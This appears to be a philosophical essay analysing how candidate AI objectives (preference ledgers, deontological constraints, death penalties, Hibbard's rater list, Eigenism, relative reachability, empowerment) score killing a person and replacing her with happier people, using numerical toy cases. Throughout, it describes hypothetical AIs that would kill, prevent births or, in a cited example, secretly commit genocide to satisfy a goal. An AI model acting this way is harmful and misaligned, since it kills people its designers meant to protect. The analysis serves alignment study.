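McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, agrees with Singer that some beings are replaceable and persons are not, but thinks the debit view cannot establish this. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Thirst is usually a *conditional* desire, which matters only if you will be alive. A *categorical* desire, such as wanting to finish a novel, gives you a reason to stay alive to fulfil it.

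The ledger accounts well for desires like thirst. But we begin life with no desires, and develop categorical ones only as our minds mature. If fulfilling them merely returned us to neutral, then on a preference theory nothing would ever be positively good for us, and no life could be worth living. McMahan concludes that fulfilling a categorical desire must be a positive good. He argues that if it is good for Ann to acquire a new ambition and fulfil it, the same should hold for Bea, which leaves Hart's challenge unanswered.

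Singer could say that a new ambition helps Ann only by serving something she already wanted, such as a good life. McMahan thinks this reply makes the theory empty, because on the debit view a good life could only mean satisfying the desires she already had. He also cites Bertrand Russell's observation that people who get everything without effort are often unhappy. If striving is part of happiness, an unmet want is not simply a deprivation.

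One could challenge the step from Ann to Bea by holding that fulfilled ambitions count only for people who will exist anyway. McMahan rejects this view because, like necessitarianism, it leaves no objection to creating someone whose every desire would be frustrated.

His other main argument concerns the impersonal value that Singer added. Suppose Bea would leave wants of strength 1 unmet but enjoy 22 points of happiness, and the objective multiplies happiness by a weight $w$ before adding it to the ledger. Creating Bea in an empty place raises the score if $22w > 1$, which requires $w$ to exceed about 0.045. Killing Ann leaves a debit of 20 and removes 20 points of happiness, so replacing her with $n$ people like Bea raises the score if

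$$n(22w - 1) > 20 + 20w.$$

At $w$ = 0.1, each new person adds 1.2 and the killing subtracts 22, so nineteen new people are enough. If a weight makes it worthwhile to create one such person, then at that weight enough of them will outweigh Ann.

The designer could instead give preferences strict priority, so that no amount of happiness compensates for an unmet preference. This keeps Ann safe, but Bea's one unmet point now outweighs all her happiness, so creating Bea would be wrong even if nobody had to die for it. McMahan concludes that Singer must accept either that persons are replaceable, at least when many replace one, or that it is wrong to create anyone.

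A designer might try to avoid this problem by giving strict priority only to the preferences of people who already exist. Bea's happiness could then outweigh her own unmet wants but not Ann's desire to live. But this rule has the same defect as absolute priority for losses, because Ann's most trivial preference would outrank the happiness of everyone not yet born.

### The appeal to non-identity

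Singer also drew support from the non-identity problem, using a case much like Parfit's two health programmes. One woman refuses a pill that would cure the fetus she is carrying. Another refuses to delay conception by three months, which would give her a different, healthy child. If the two women act equally wrongly, it seems that creating a better-off individual can matter as much as benefiting an existing one.

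McMahan replies that the same number of people exist whatever each woman chooses. Replacement changes the number, since route A contains one person and route B contains two. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Both add sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons for each are equally strong. A committed total utilitarian would accept that they are, but someone can agree with Singer about the two women without accepting this.

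The appeal also conflicts with Singer's own theory. If satisfying an existing preference matters more than creating impersonal value, giving Ann a benefit she wants should matter more than creating a person who is better off by the same amount. But the judgement that the two women act equally wrongly implies that both benefits matter equally.

McMahan concludes that Ann's fate never depended on Singer's choice between preferences and happiness. A utilitarian theory makes persons replaceable if it counts benefits to people who exist only because of the act, however it defines welfare. Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, writes that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of his own combined view. By then Singer had become a hedonistic utilitarian, and he left younger philosophers to answer his critics.

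### Thwarted aims

One can give up the ledger and still hold that death does more than prevent future happiness. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, treats the interruption of someone's plans, projects and goals as bad in itself. A penalty of more than 2 points for thwarting Ann's projects would spare her, as the penalty for killing would, but its size would depend on the victim. It could be large for someone in the middle of raising a child and zero for someone whose death is a mercy. Chappell proposes it as protection against replacement by someone only slightly happier, so Bea's happiness could still outweigh it if she were much happier than Ann.

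Chappell also defends utilitarians against the charge that they treat people as receptacles for welfare. He imagines Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poisoned people and is as indifferent about whom to save as she would be about choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. He says her indifference is a moral mistake because it treats both people as means to a total. In his view, a better utilitarian cares about each person's welfare separately and feels torn. When she helps one, the other's loss is outweighed but not cancelled, and she regrets it for that person's sake.

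Critics have questioned whether valuing total welfare differs from valuing each person's welfare. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes Seth Lazar's objection that total welfare just is everyone's welfare taken together, so anyone who values the total already values its parts. An example in *Value Receptacles* helps answer this objection. People choosing which foot to have massaged don't care which foot gets the pleasure, because each foot's pleasure matters to them only as part of a total. Someone could value people in the same way, but that seems wrong.

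The difference matters for judging Connie's character, but it doesn't protect Ann. An objective that adds up separate concerns for each person ranks outcomes exactly as a single concern for the sum does. An AI that cared about Ann in Chappell's way would still kill her if Bea's gain were large enough, though with regret.

Penalizing thwarted aims also requires the AI to remember what people wanted. McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, a draft from 1992, considers an Epicurean objection that death eliminates desires rather than frustrating them, since a desire that no longer exists cannot go unsatisfied. He replies that if Ann survived but lost her desire to finish her novel, that loss would be a poor substitute for finishing it. Losing the desire by dying should then be bad too.

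An AI whose state listed only current wants would treat the Epicurean objection as correct. The dead want nothing, so killing Ann would clear all her unmet wants from the list. Recording her wants at the moment of death isn't enough either, since the AI could spend year two convincing her that the novel was worthless and kill her once she had given it up. To penalize the killing correctly, the AI needs to know which aims she held earlier and how she lost them. It also needs to predict whether those aims would have succeeded had she lived, because death prevents only the successes that would otherwise have happened.

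Even a perfect record of people's aims would miss much of what they lose when they die. McMahan points out that a teenager may care little about things that would matter to him in middle age, and that many people want children only after becoming parents. He also notes that a theory based only on desires implies, absurdly, that an infant's death may be bad for it if it is awake but not if it is asleep.

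### How strongly people are tied to their own futures

McMahan's own account of death starts from the good life that a victim loses, whether or not the victim wants it. He doesn't count all of that life equally. If he did, the worst time to die would be immediately after beginning to exist, when the most life lies ahead, and a fetus's death would be a greater misfortune for it than a young adult's. In McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly she is connected to herself at the time when it would come. In a simple version, if $b_k$ is the good in future year $k$ and $c_k$ is a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the connection, her interest in living on is

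$$I = \sum_k c_k b_k.$$

The connections include memories, lasting beliefs and traits of character, and intentions that she later carries out. McMahan also counts the bare continuity of consciousness, because of another of Williams's thought experiments. If you knew that someone was about to erase your memories and personality, leave your brain conscious, and then torture your body, it would still be rational to fear the torture.

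According to McMahan, the reason to satisfy an interest is stronger than the impersonal reason to produce the same benefit by creating somebody. He gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose an objective counts a death as the victim's interest in living plus one tenth of the good life lost. It also counts one tenth of the good in a new person's life, so a life containing 800 points counts as 80.

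| Victim | Good life lost | Average connection | Interest | One tenth of life lost | Total cost | New lives needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn with a short, difficult life ahead | 120 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 12 | 14.4 | 1 |
| Healthy newborn | 800 | 0.02 | 16 | 80 | 96 | 2 |
| 20-year-old | 600 | 0.5 | 300 | 60 | 360 | 5 |

The first row matches a view that McMahan defends. Many people think there is a reason to end a pregnancy and conceive a different child if the fetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and poor in quality. McMahan argues that someone who accepts this late in pregnancy should also accept it for a premature infant who is less developed than the fetus. In the last row, five new lives can replace a 20-year-old, though one cannot. McMahan recognizes this problem in his account and says that a very large number of better-off people could outweigh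 even a strong interest in living.

An AI using this account would give the least protection to people whose connections to their own futures are weak. It would also have to track whether each person's brain keeps functioning. On Derek Parfit's early view, destroying Ann's body and creating a perfect replica at the same moment would be as good for her as surviving. McMahan disagrees because he thinks the same functioning brain must sustain the connections. The end state with the replica could match the one with Ann in every detail, so the AI could tell that she had died only from a record of what happened in between.

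The account has difficulty with injuries before birth. A fetus has hardly any interest in its distant future, so a non-fatal injury does little to frustrate its interests at the time. The injury may not frustrate the child's later interests either, because it can change which friends, work and values she ends up with, and an adult who loves her life may have no reason to wish for the one she would have had without the injury. McMahan grants that such an injury still seems seriously wrong. An AI that shaped people from before birth could therefore do considerable damage without frustrating many of the interests they ended up with.

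Interests don't fully explain the wrongness of killing adults either. McMahan describes a man who has one day left and will spend it lying in bed. His interest in living through that day is weak, but killing him seems seriously wrong. McMahan explains this by the respect we owe an autonomous person. The unpaid debits, thwarted aims and frustrated interests in Ann's case are also the same whether the AI or an illness ends her life, so none of them can explain what is wrong with killing in particular.

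### Killing one person to prevent two killings

McMahan therefore adds *deontological constraints*, which limit what an agent may do even when doing it would have better results. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, defines a constraint against a type of act as a ban on performing it even to prevent two or more other people from each doing something comparable. Buckland (2021), in *Agent-Relativity and the Status of Deontological Restrictions*, distinguishes between refraining from a kind of act and promoting its non-occurrence. *On Defending Deontology* (1998) notes that a constraint need not hold in every emergency. Someone who refuses to kill for a slight improvement in the world already rejects the view that only an act's consequences matter.

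The case of the two strangers who will each commit a murder unless the AI kills Ann can show how this differs from a penalty. If Ann and the two other potential victims each have 20 points of welfare remaining, killing Ann leaves 40 points and one killing, while sparing her leaves 20 points and two killings. If the AI itself has instead released two armed drones that will each kill someone unless it kills Ann, the welfare figures stay the same, but all the possible killings are now the AI's own.

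| Rule | Strangers: kill Ann | Strangers: spare Ann | AI's drones: kill Ann | AI's drones: spare Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 100 for every killing | −60 | −180 | −60 | −180 |
| Charge 100 for each of the AI's own killings | −60 | 20 | −60 | −180 |
| Forbid the AI to kill now | forbidden | 20 | forbidden | 20 |

Raising the penalty for every killing makes the problem worse, because with a penalty of $K$, the AI in both cases scores 20 + $K$ points more by killing Ann than by sparing her. A designer who multiplied the penalty by a thousand in response to the danger would give the AI a much stronger reason to kill her.

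Charging only for the AI's own killings protects Ann from the strangers' case but not from the drones. It also has a price. If killing her prevented seven murders by strangers, the score would be 140 − 100 = 40 against 20 for sparing her, and the AI would kill her. A constraint works differently, because it removes the forbidden acts before the AI compares the rest:

$$\max_{a \in P(h)} V(h, a),$$

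where $P(h)$ is the set of permitted acts after history $h$, and $V$ is the value the AI expects from an act. Bea's welfare can affect $V$, but it cannot put killing Ann back into $P(h)$. This also settles the case of replacement without the claim in *Against Animal Replaceability* that Bea's life is not a consequence of the killing. It can be a consequence, even a very good one, of an act the AI may not perform.

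Some philosophers think that a ranking of outcomes can account for constraints on acts. Portmore argues that constraints fit better within a form of act-consequentialism in which different agents rank outcomes differently. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* argues that all moral theories with constraints assess states of the world in the first person. If that is right, a score can account for the wrong, but only if it can distinguish "I am killing Ann" from "somebody is killing Ann". A camera recording that shows unit 7 killing Ann is not enough unless the AI knows that it is itself unit 7. The drone example shows that the score also has to single out the present act, since a tally of everything the AI ever does would still favour killing her.

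### Exceptions to the constraint

An absolute ban is hard to defend. Emet observes in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that it would forbid intentionally killing an innocent person even to prevent the annihilation of all sentient life. McMahan also thinks that constraints can be overridden in extreme conditions. He accepts that replacing a person could be permissible in principle, as long as it never is in practice.

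An assurance that holds only "in practice" is weaker when the agent is a powerful AI. Suppose the AI's constraint against killing stops applying once a killing would produce a million points of welfare. No human murderer could produce that much, but an AI would reach the threshold if it could create about 45,500 people like Bea. The exception would then bring back the many-for-one problem. A designer could avoid this by counting toward the threshold only deaths prevented among people who will exist anyway. The AI could then kill one person to save a city, but creating new people would never justify a killing.

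McMahan also thinks the strength of a constraint depends on the victim's moral status, which comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities. Animals without self-awareness can therefore still be replaceable. An AI therefore has to judge a victim's psychological capacities before it knows how strongly the constraint applies, and if it misjudges them, it could give a person only the protection meant for an animal such as a mouse.

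McMahan keeps the reasons based on interests alongside the constraint against killing, and an AI would need both. Ann's interest in living gives the AI a reason to treat her illness, which a ban on killing does not. If she dies of the illness, Bea's welfare gives the AI a reason to look after Bea. Bea's welfare still counts even if the AI breaks the constraint and kills Ann, whereas under the no-credit rule it would not.

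### Which killings are the AI's own

An AI that penalizes every killing must establish how each person died, whereas one that obeys a constraint against killing must predict whether its own next action would be a killing. This is easy if the action is giving someone a lethal injection. But the AI could also pay someone to kill Ann, build a second AI that will kill her, or persuade a doctor to switch off her ventilator. *On Defending Deontology* says that the agent must not "do or sanction" such killings, which rules out hiring the killer. Whether it also rules out building the second AI depends on what the first AI knew at the time.

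It is harder to trace a death to the AI when the AI acted long before it. Suppose that on the first day, before Ann exists, the AI installs a machine that will kill whoever lives there at the end of year two. Nobody is there to be killed when the AI installs the machine, and the AI does nothing when it goes off. Under a rule that counts an act as a killing only if the victim is alive at the time of the act, the AI kills no one on either day. To recognise that it caused Ann's death, the AI needs a causal record that goes back to before her birth, or it must treat installing the machine as a killing in advance.

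Risk is a further difficulty, because almost anything an AI does might kill someone. A ban on every act with any chance of killing would leave it unable to drive a van. The designer might forbid only acts with at least a 1 percent chance of causing a death, but the AI could then carry out a plan of 200 acts that each have an independent 0.9 percent chance of killing Ann. Every act would pass, yet the chance that she dies would be

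$$1 - 0.991^{200} \approx 0.84.$$

To catch this, the constraint has to apply to whole plans, and the AI has to keep count of the risks it has already imposed on her. Otherwise the AI could divide the plan into short ones and judge each without counting the earlier risks.

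## Writing the past into the objective: memory terms and ties to existing people

A constraint on killing requires a record of what the AI has done to Ann, but that record isn't part of the score. A designer could instead build the past into the score. Some objectives subtract something for people who have died. Others favour the people who exist at a certain date, or whatever remains connected to them.

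### A penalty for every year of death

If an objective adds up only the welfare in each moment, killing a happy person and never creating her look alike, because both leave the world with one happy life fewer. Most people think killing is far worse, even if the victim is a hermit whom nobody will miss. One way to capture the difference is to keep a list of everyone who has been born, and subtract $p$ points each year for every person on it who is dead:

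$$V = \sum_t (W_t - p\,D_t).$$

Here $W_t$ is the total welfare in year $t$ and $D_t$ is the number of dead people on the list. In route B, Ann is dead in years three and four, so B scores 42 − 2$p$. At $p$ = 1 it ties with route A at 40, and at $p$ = 5 it drops to 32. Route C also drops to 32, because the list doesn't show how Ann died.

Unlike a one-off charge, this penalty grows with time. Bea's extra point a year can never catch up with a yearly loss of more than one point, and the loss continues after Bea's own life ends. Suppose whoever is alive in year four dies at the end of it, and the AI keeps counting until year $T$. If Bea's life contains $b$ points in total, killing Ann scores higher only if

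$$b > 20 + p(T-2).$$

If $p = 1$ and the count runs for 1,000 years, Bea would need more than 1,018 points from her two years of life.

The penalty also gives the AI a reason to bring Ann back, if it can, rather than create an equally happy stranger. Many people would welcome that, but on a large scale it could be disastrous for the living. Roughly 100 billion people have died, and about 8 billion are alive. If each living person has a welfare of 10 a year, the living add 80 billion points a year, while at $p$ = 1 the dead subtract 100 billion. An AI that could resurrect everyone one year sooner by reducing the welfare of the living to zero for a year would do it. If resurrection is impossible, the people already dead don't affect the AI's choice, since every future contains the same penalty for them.

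The worst problem concerns people who have not been born yet. By year $T$ after a birth, someone who lives for $L$ years at welfare $w$ has added

$$wL - p(T-L)$$

to the score. This becomes negative once $T$ exceeds $L(1 + w/p)$. For eighty years at a welfare of 10, with $p$ = 1, that happens after 880 years. An AI that looks 10,000 years ahead scores this good life at 800 − 9,920 = −9,120, and so has a strong reason to prevent it. If it could do so only by killing the future mother forty years early, it would lose 40 × (10 + 1) = 440 points and gain 9,120. A smaller penalty only postpones the result.

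Discounting can make births worthwhile again, but it also makes the yearly penalty equivalent to a one-off penalty. At $\gamma$ = 0.99, losing $p$ every year from the time of death is the same as losing 100$p$ at once, which Bea's happiness could outweigh if it were great enough.

### Measuring the loss against a person's best year

A second version subtracts, each year, the gap between each person's present welfare and the highest welfare she has ever had. Dead people count as having zero welfare, so Ann's gap is 10 in each year after her death. Routes B and C then score 42 − 20 = 22, and Bea's welfare would have to exceed 20 a year to make killing Ann worthwhile under this version.

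This version also penalizes welfare losses to people who stay alive. Suppose one person has a welfare of 50, and the AI could lower it to 25 to create a second person at 25. The total would stay at 50, but the first person's gap of 25 would lower the score to 25, so the AI doesn't make the change.

But under this objective, a wonderful year can lower the total score. Four years at 10 score 40. If Ann's second year is 30 instead, her yearly scores are 10, 30, −10 and −10, for a total of 20, even though no year has become worse. An AI with this objective would keep Ann from having the best year of her life unless it could make all her later years equally good.

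It also makes the problem with births worse. A life at constant welfare contributes $wL - w(T-L) = w(2L-T)$, which becomes negative once the count runs for more than twice the length of the life. After that, happier lives lower the score more, so the AI would have the most reason to prevent the births of the happiest children.

The objective could include a memory term for good lives as well as deaths. If the AI adds each dead person's average welfare to the score of every later year, many short happy lives score more than one long one. Multiplying the average by the length of the life fixes that, but over a long enough future it again amounts to adding up welfare. Multiplying the average by the square of the length does favour longer lives. This is the same as multiplying a life's total welfare by its length, so route A scores 40 × 4 = 160 and route B scores 20 × 2 + 22 × 2 = 84.

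However, this rule can favour killing someone just as her life improves. Suppose Ann has suffered for forty years at −10 and would now have twenty years at 5. If the AI kills her, her life scores −400 × 40 = −16,000. If she lives, it scores −300 × 60 = −18,000, because the extra years magnify her earlier suffering. The rule would also give all of a scarce life-extending drug to one person. If two people would each live for fifty years at 10 and the drug can add fifty years in total, giving all fifty to one person scores 125,000, while splitting them equally scores 112,500.

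### Charging once, or only for killings

The simplest remedy for the problem with births is to penalize each death once. A life of eighty years at 10 per year then scores 800 minus the penalty, however far ahead the AI looks. But since everyone dies eventually, every birth leads to one penalty, so the rule is in effect a critical level that the AI subtracts at the end of a life instead of the beginning.

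Penalizing only killings avoids this, because the AI then loses no points for creating a person who will die naturally. A designer could combine this rule with the yearly penalty by subtracting $p$ points each year for every person the AI has killed.

In the table below, the routes stop at the end of year four with the last occupant still alive. The final column shows what one extra life of eighty years at 10 adds to the score over 10,000 years.

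| Charge | A | B | C | One extra life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a year for each dead person | 40 | 32 | 32 | −48,800 |
| Yearly gap from each person's best year | 40 | 22 | 22 | −98,400 |
| 5 once for each death | 40 | 37 | 37 | 795 |
| 5 once for each killing | 40 | 37 | 42 | 800 |
| 5 a year for each person the AI has killed | 40 | 32 | 42 | 800 |

The last rule looks the best of the five, but it fails if one death makes room for several people. Replacing Ann with two people like Bea raises the yearly score from 10 to 22, a gain of 12 against a yearly penalty of 5. If others replace them when they die, the gain never ends. The designer would need to know in advance how many people an AI could support with the space and resources that one person uses.

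Another remedy is to penalize only the deaths of people who have already been born when the AI makes its decision. An unborn child's eventual death then doesn't count against creating her. But the objective also wouldn't penalize building a factory that will create people and painlessly destroy them a moment later, or using a poison that will shorten the lives of people not yet conceived. The AI would have a reason to prevent these deaths only after the victims had been born.

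### A list of people whose judgements count

An objective can also score each possible future by the preferences of particular people, instead of by counting deaths. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai considers an AI that adds up the preferences of everyone who ever exists in a possible history. Such an AI might kill everybody and create new people who are easier to satisfy. Counting only the preferences of people alive when the AI decides removes this incentive, but the objective then changes as people are born and die.

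Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, works out a design of this kind in detail. The AI first learns a model of the world, including a model of every person in a set $D$. The set contains everyone alive when the AI starts to act, and the designers can simply write out the list. To evaluate a possible future, the AI lets the model of each person explore a simulation of it and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It then averages the ratings:

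$$U(z) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f\big(u_d^{\text{now}}(z)\big).$$

Here $z$ is a possible future and $u_d^{\text{now}}$ is the rating that person $d$ would give it with her present values. The function $f$ rises fastest at low ratings, so helping dissatisfied people counts for more. Using present values stops the AI from altering people to make them easier to please, and fixing $D$ stops it from creating new people who are easy to please.

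If Ann is the only person on the list, her safety depends on her own judgement. She may give 0.9 to a future in which she lives on and 0.1 to one in which Bea replaces her. The AI then spares her, however happy Bea would be. But if Ann is unusually selfless and prefers Bea's future, the AI kills her based on a model of her judgement, without asking her.

Other people's ratings can also outweigh Ann's, even on whether she lives. Hibbard limits each rating to between 0 and 1, which he compares to the principle of one person, one vote. Suppose a hundred people are on the list, and the other ninety-nine each rate a future without Ann 0.02 higher than one with her. If we leave out $f$, they add 1.98 to that future's total, while Ann can subtract at most 1.

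Hibbard also considers what to do when people on the list die. Suppose one person rates the future at 0.8 and another at 0.2, for an average of 0.5. If the AI drops dead people from the average, killing the dissatisfied person raises it to 0.8. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead on the list with a rating of 0, so the killing lowers the average to 0.4. This would not work if the AI maximised the lowest rating instead of the average, because after one death the minimum would stay at 0 and nothing the AI did could improve the score.

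The list is harder to maintain. The AI can keep consulting models of the original members long after they die, so a fixed list would impose one generation's values on all later generations. Hibbard thinks this would be a catastrophe, like having to live today by the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore wants the AI to relearn people's values periodically and redefine its objective, whether or not the change scores well under the current one. He suggests the existing members decide by consensus who counts as human, so that the list can include new kinds of beings.

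Updating the list brings back part of the original danger. Suppose the list has a thousand people, and a company builds 9,000 artificial minds that are pleased with almost anything. If the members admit them, the new minds will have nine tenths of the votes. An AI that considers only the current list gains nothing by creating such minds, but it will stop other people from creating them only if the current members object strongly enough.

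The ratings may also fail to reflect how Ann died. In Hibbard's design, each model explores only a short interval at the end of a possible history. In year four, routes B and C look the same to a model exploring them, with Bea alive and content, unless Ann's model happens to find evidence of the killing. The AI also rates earlier years, but a painless killing that nobody notices might attract little attention there.

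Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, propose that people judge the whole transition, including the starting state, the action and the outcome. In one of their examples, designers tell an AI to make all people flourish, and it carries out a secret genocide until only a few people remain, all flourishing and unaware of what happened. The outcome satisfies the instruction, but the way the AI reached it would horrify people alive today. Aliman and Kester want the objective to include that reaction, perhaps measured by letting people experience possible futures in virtual reality.

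Judging transitions lets people distinguish Ann's murder from her illness, but it protects her only as long as the judges disapprove of murder. Aliman and Kester expect judgements to vary between cultures and over time, and they want society to keep revising the objective. If a later society came to approve of replacing people, its AI's objective would reward replacing them.

### Weighting welfare by connection

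A person is either on Hibbard's list or not. *Eigenism*, by Dan Hendrycks, makes ties to the present a matter of degree. It starts from a *pattern* $u$, which is everything that makes up the identity of a person, an AI or a community, such as memories, values and relationships. An outcome's value is everyone's welfare, weighted by how much of the pattern each of them carries:

$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i)\,w(i).$$

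Here $w(i)$ is the welfare of individual $i$, and $c_u(i)$ is a number from 0 to 1 for that individual's connectedness to the pattern. In a simplified version, *Eigenism* treats the pattern as a set of independent pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it:

$$c_u(i) = \sum_{X \text{ carried by } i} \frac{q_X}{n_X}.$$

Here $q_X$ is the fraction of the pattern's information that piece $X$ contains, and $n_X$ is the number of active individuals who carry the piece. Substituting this into the first formula and adding up by pieces instead of individuals gives

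$$S_u = \sum_X q_X\,\bar{w}_X,$$

where $\bar{w}_X$ is the average welfare of everyone who carries $X$. So each piece contributes its carriers' average welfare, in proportion to its size, and a piece that nobody carries any more contributes nothing.

An appendix to *Eigenism* lets us check this. It adds $M$ barely happy strangers to a community of $N$ flourishing people. The strangers carry only generic information, such as a common language, which makes up a fraction $g$ of the community's pattern. Before they arrive, the average welfare of those who carry the generic part is $w_{\text{high}}$. Afterwards it is $(N w_{\text{high}} + M w_{\text{low}})/(N+M)$. The score therefore changes by

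$$\Delta S = g\,\frac{M}{N+M}\,(w_{\text{low}} - w_{\text{high}}),$$

which is exactly the appendix's result. Hendrycks uses it to show that adding vast numbers of barely happy people lowers the score instead of raising it.

If Bea would carry a fifth of Ann's pattern as it stands at the end of year two, sparing Ann is worth 10 a year and killing her leaves 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 a year. Route A therefore scores 40 and route B 24.4. Creating a thousand people like Bea instead of one would not raise route B's score, because their average welfare would still be 11. Few of the other objectives prevent trading one person for many as effectively.

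A single Bea with welfare above 50 a year would still outweigh Ann. The appendix covers only newcomers who are worse off than the community, and its result changes sign if they are better off. The AI could also make Bea more like Ann. If it gave her 95 percent of Ann's pattern, her welfare of 11 would count as 10.45, and the AI would kill Ann. Ann's death counts as a loss only to the extent that nobody else has her pattern. Routes B and C both score 24.4, because an illness destroys the same information as a murder.

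Whether the objective favors killing everyone and replacing them with happier people also depends on how quickly the weights fade. Suppose everyone alive has forty years left at 10 points a year, and four fifths of the community's pattern will disappear with them, so that successors count one fifth as much. Natural successors at 10 would then contribute 2 points a year, and happier replacements at 11 would contribute 2.2. Killing everyone now would lose 7.8 points a year for forty years, or 312 points, and then gain 0.2 a year. If the weights stayed constant, the gain would make up the loss after another 1,560 years. But Hendrycks expects connectedness to fade as information degrades from one generation to the next. If it halved every century, the total later gain would never exceed about 29 points, too few to make up the loss.

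### Averages and who pulls them down

Because each piece contributes an average, some of the familiar objections to average utilitarianism apply to Eigenism. Suppose everyone in a community of $N$ people shares a fraction $g$ of the pattern, and each person alone carries an equal part of the rest. The AI considers killing someone with welfare $w$, when the others average $W$. The average over the shared part rises, adding $g(W-w)/N$ to the score. The victim's own part disappears, subtracting $(1-g)w/N$. Killing her raises the score whenever

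$$w < gW.$$

If the community shares a fifth of its pattern and the others average 10, the AI gains by killing anyone whose welfare is below 2, even if her life is worth living. A person above that threshold is protected by the part of the pattern that only she carries. People who closely resemble their neighbours have much less protection, and so would copies of an AI. *Eigenism* compares deleting identical copies to closing browser tabs, but the formula would also favour deleting copies that are slightly less happy than the others.

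Misery causes two further problems. First, as with lifetime averaging, adding people whose lives are bad can raise the score if the average is already even lower. Second, the number of people added has little effect on the score, even when they are suffering. Suppose a community of 1,000 people at a welfare of 10 could be joined by either 9,000 or nine million strangers in agony. The fraction $M/(N+M)$ is 0.9 in the first case and almost 1 in the second, so under this measure a thousand times as many victims makes the outcome only about 11 percent worse.

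Some objections to lifetime averaging don't apply to eigenism. The welfare of people who died long ago, such as Euclid, makes no difference, because only active carriers count. Eigenism also explains why depleting resources is wrong without identifying a victim. Whichever people exist later, they will carry parts of our pattern, and it is better for those parts if their carriers have a welfare of 40 rather than 15. Ann also gets extra protection as an existing person, because she carries parts that no one else does. Meacham's sum of harms didn't provide this protection.

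The AI's priorities depend heavily on whose pattern it uses. Hendrycks hopes that an AI with a long private history with particular people will protect them as part of itself. To illustrate the weights, *Eigenism* estimates a typical person's connectedness at 0.093 for a spouse and about 0.007 for all 8.1 billion human strangers together. With those weights, one extra point for the spouse outweighs a loss of 10 points for every stranger on Earth. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and adds that harming strangers damages one's reputation and the norms one depends on. An AI that no longer needed anybody's cooperation would have less reason to care about that damage. Using a community's pattern spreads the weight more widely, but the designer must then choose the community.

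An optional variant is meant to give irreplaceable people something close to a right. It replaces their welfare $w$ with $\ln w$, which falls towards minus infinity as welfare approaches zero, the level the variant assigns to death. No finite gain for other people could then compensate for killing an irreplaceable person. But the appendix then adjusts the formula to handle negative welfare, and the adjusted version uses $\ln(w+1)$. This equals 0 at zero welfare, so the infinite penalty disappears and a large enough benefit to others can again justify the killing.

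### Penalties for departing from a baseline

Some objectives tie the AI to the world as it would otherwise have been. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one in 2018 called *relative reachability*. It penalises the AI for making states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the AI had done nothing. Added to yearly welfare, the penalty gives

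$$V = \sum_t\left[W_t - \frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(0,\;R(b_t,x) - R(s_t,x)\big)\right].$$

$R(s,x)$ measures from 0 to 1 how easily the AI can get from state $s$ to state $x$. The baseline state is $b_t$, $|S|$ is the number of possible states, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose Ann's world has three possible states: Ann lives there, Bea lives there, or it is empty. While Ann is alive, all three are reachable. Killing her makes the first permanently unreachable, which lowers the score by $\beta/3$ a year. At $\beta$ = 15, route B scores 42 − 10 = 32. Route C still scores 42, because the illness would have killed Ann even if the AI had done nothing. So this objective can distinguish a murder from an unavoidable death without a list of who has died.

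Two design choices can undo this. If the baseline is the world on the first day instead of the world without the AI's actions, the AI incurs the same penalty for the illness as for the murder. If the states record only how well off the occupant is, killing Ann makes nothing unreachable, since the AI can always make some other occupant's welfare 10. The penalty is also finite, so a large gain in welfare can outweigh it.

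Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that relative reachability measures what the AI can still bring about rather than what people can. An AI that froze Ann and replaced her with Bea could avoid most of the penalty if it kept a reliable way to thaw Ann. It could still reach every state, even though Ann could do nothing while frozen.

### Preserving people's power

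Heitzig and Potham propose an objective based on what people can achieve. It doesn't try to discover anyone's actual goals. Instead, it considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates how likely each person would be to attain each of them, with a discount for delay. Call this estimate $C_h^g$ for person $h$ and goal $g$. The person's power, measured in bits, is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \big(C_h^g\big)^\zeta.$$

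A value of $\zeta$ above 1 favours reliable options over gambles. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The AI then combines everyone's power at each moment, and combines the moments over time:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad L = -\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u \ge t}\gamma^{u-t}\,2^{-\eta P_u}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

The parameter $\xi$ protects the least powerful, $\eta$ discourages unequal power over time, and $\rho$ discourages uncertainty. The protection from $\xi$ is strong enough that, at $\xi = 3$, if eight people have one bit of power each, no gain for seven of them can make up for the eighth losing that bit.

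That protection doesn't extend to replacing one person with another, because of two axioms that Heitzig and Potham state. Under *anonymity*, present power depends only on how many people have each level of power, so swapping Ann for an equally powerful Bea doesn't change it. Under *momentism*, a trajectory's value depends only on the sequence of these momentary totals. Killing Ann reduces her power shortly beforehand, because she can no longer attain goals that take longer than she has left. After her death, the effect on the total depends on whom it includes.

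Suppose Ann has 3 bits, Bea would have 4, and a dead or absent person has 0, the value that Heitzig and Potham give to somebody whose actions make no difference to a certain outcome. With $\xi$ = 1, year three looks like this:

| Who is in the sum | Ann lives | Bea has replaced her | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 3.00 | 4.00 | Replacement |
| Everyone born so far | 3.00 | −0.09 | Ann lives |
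| Everyone who could exist | −0.17 | −0.09 | Replacement |

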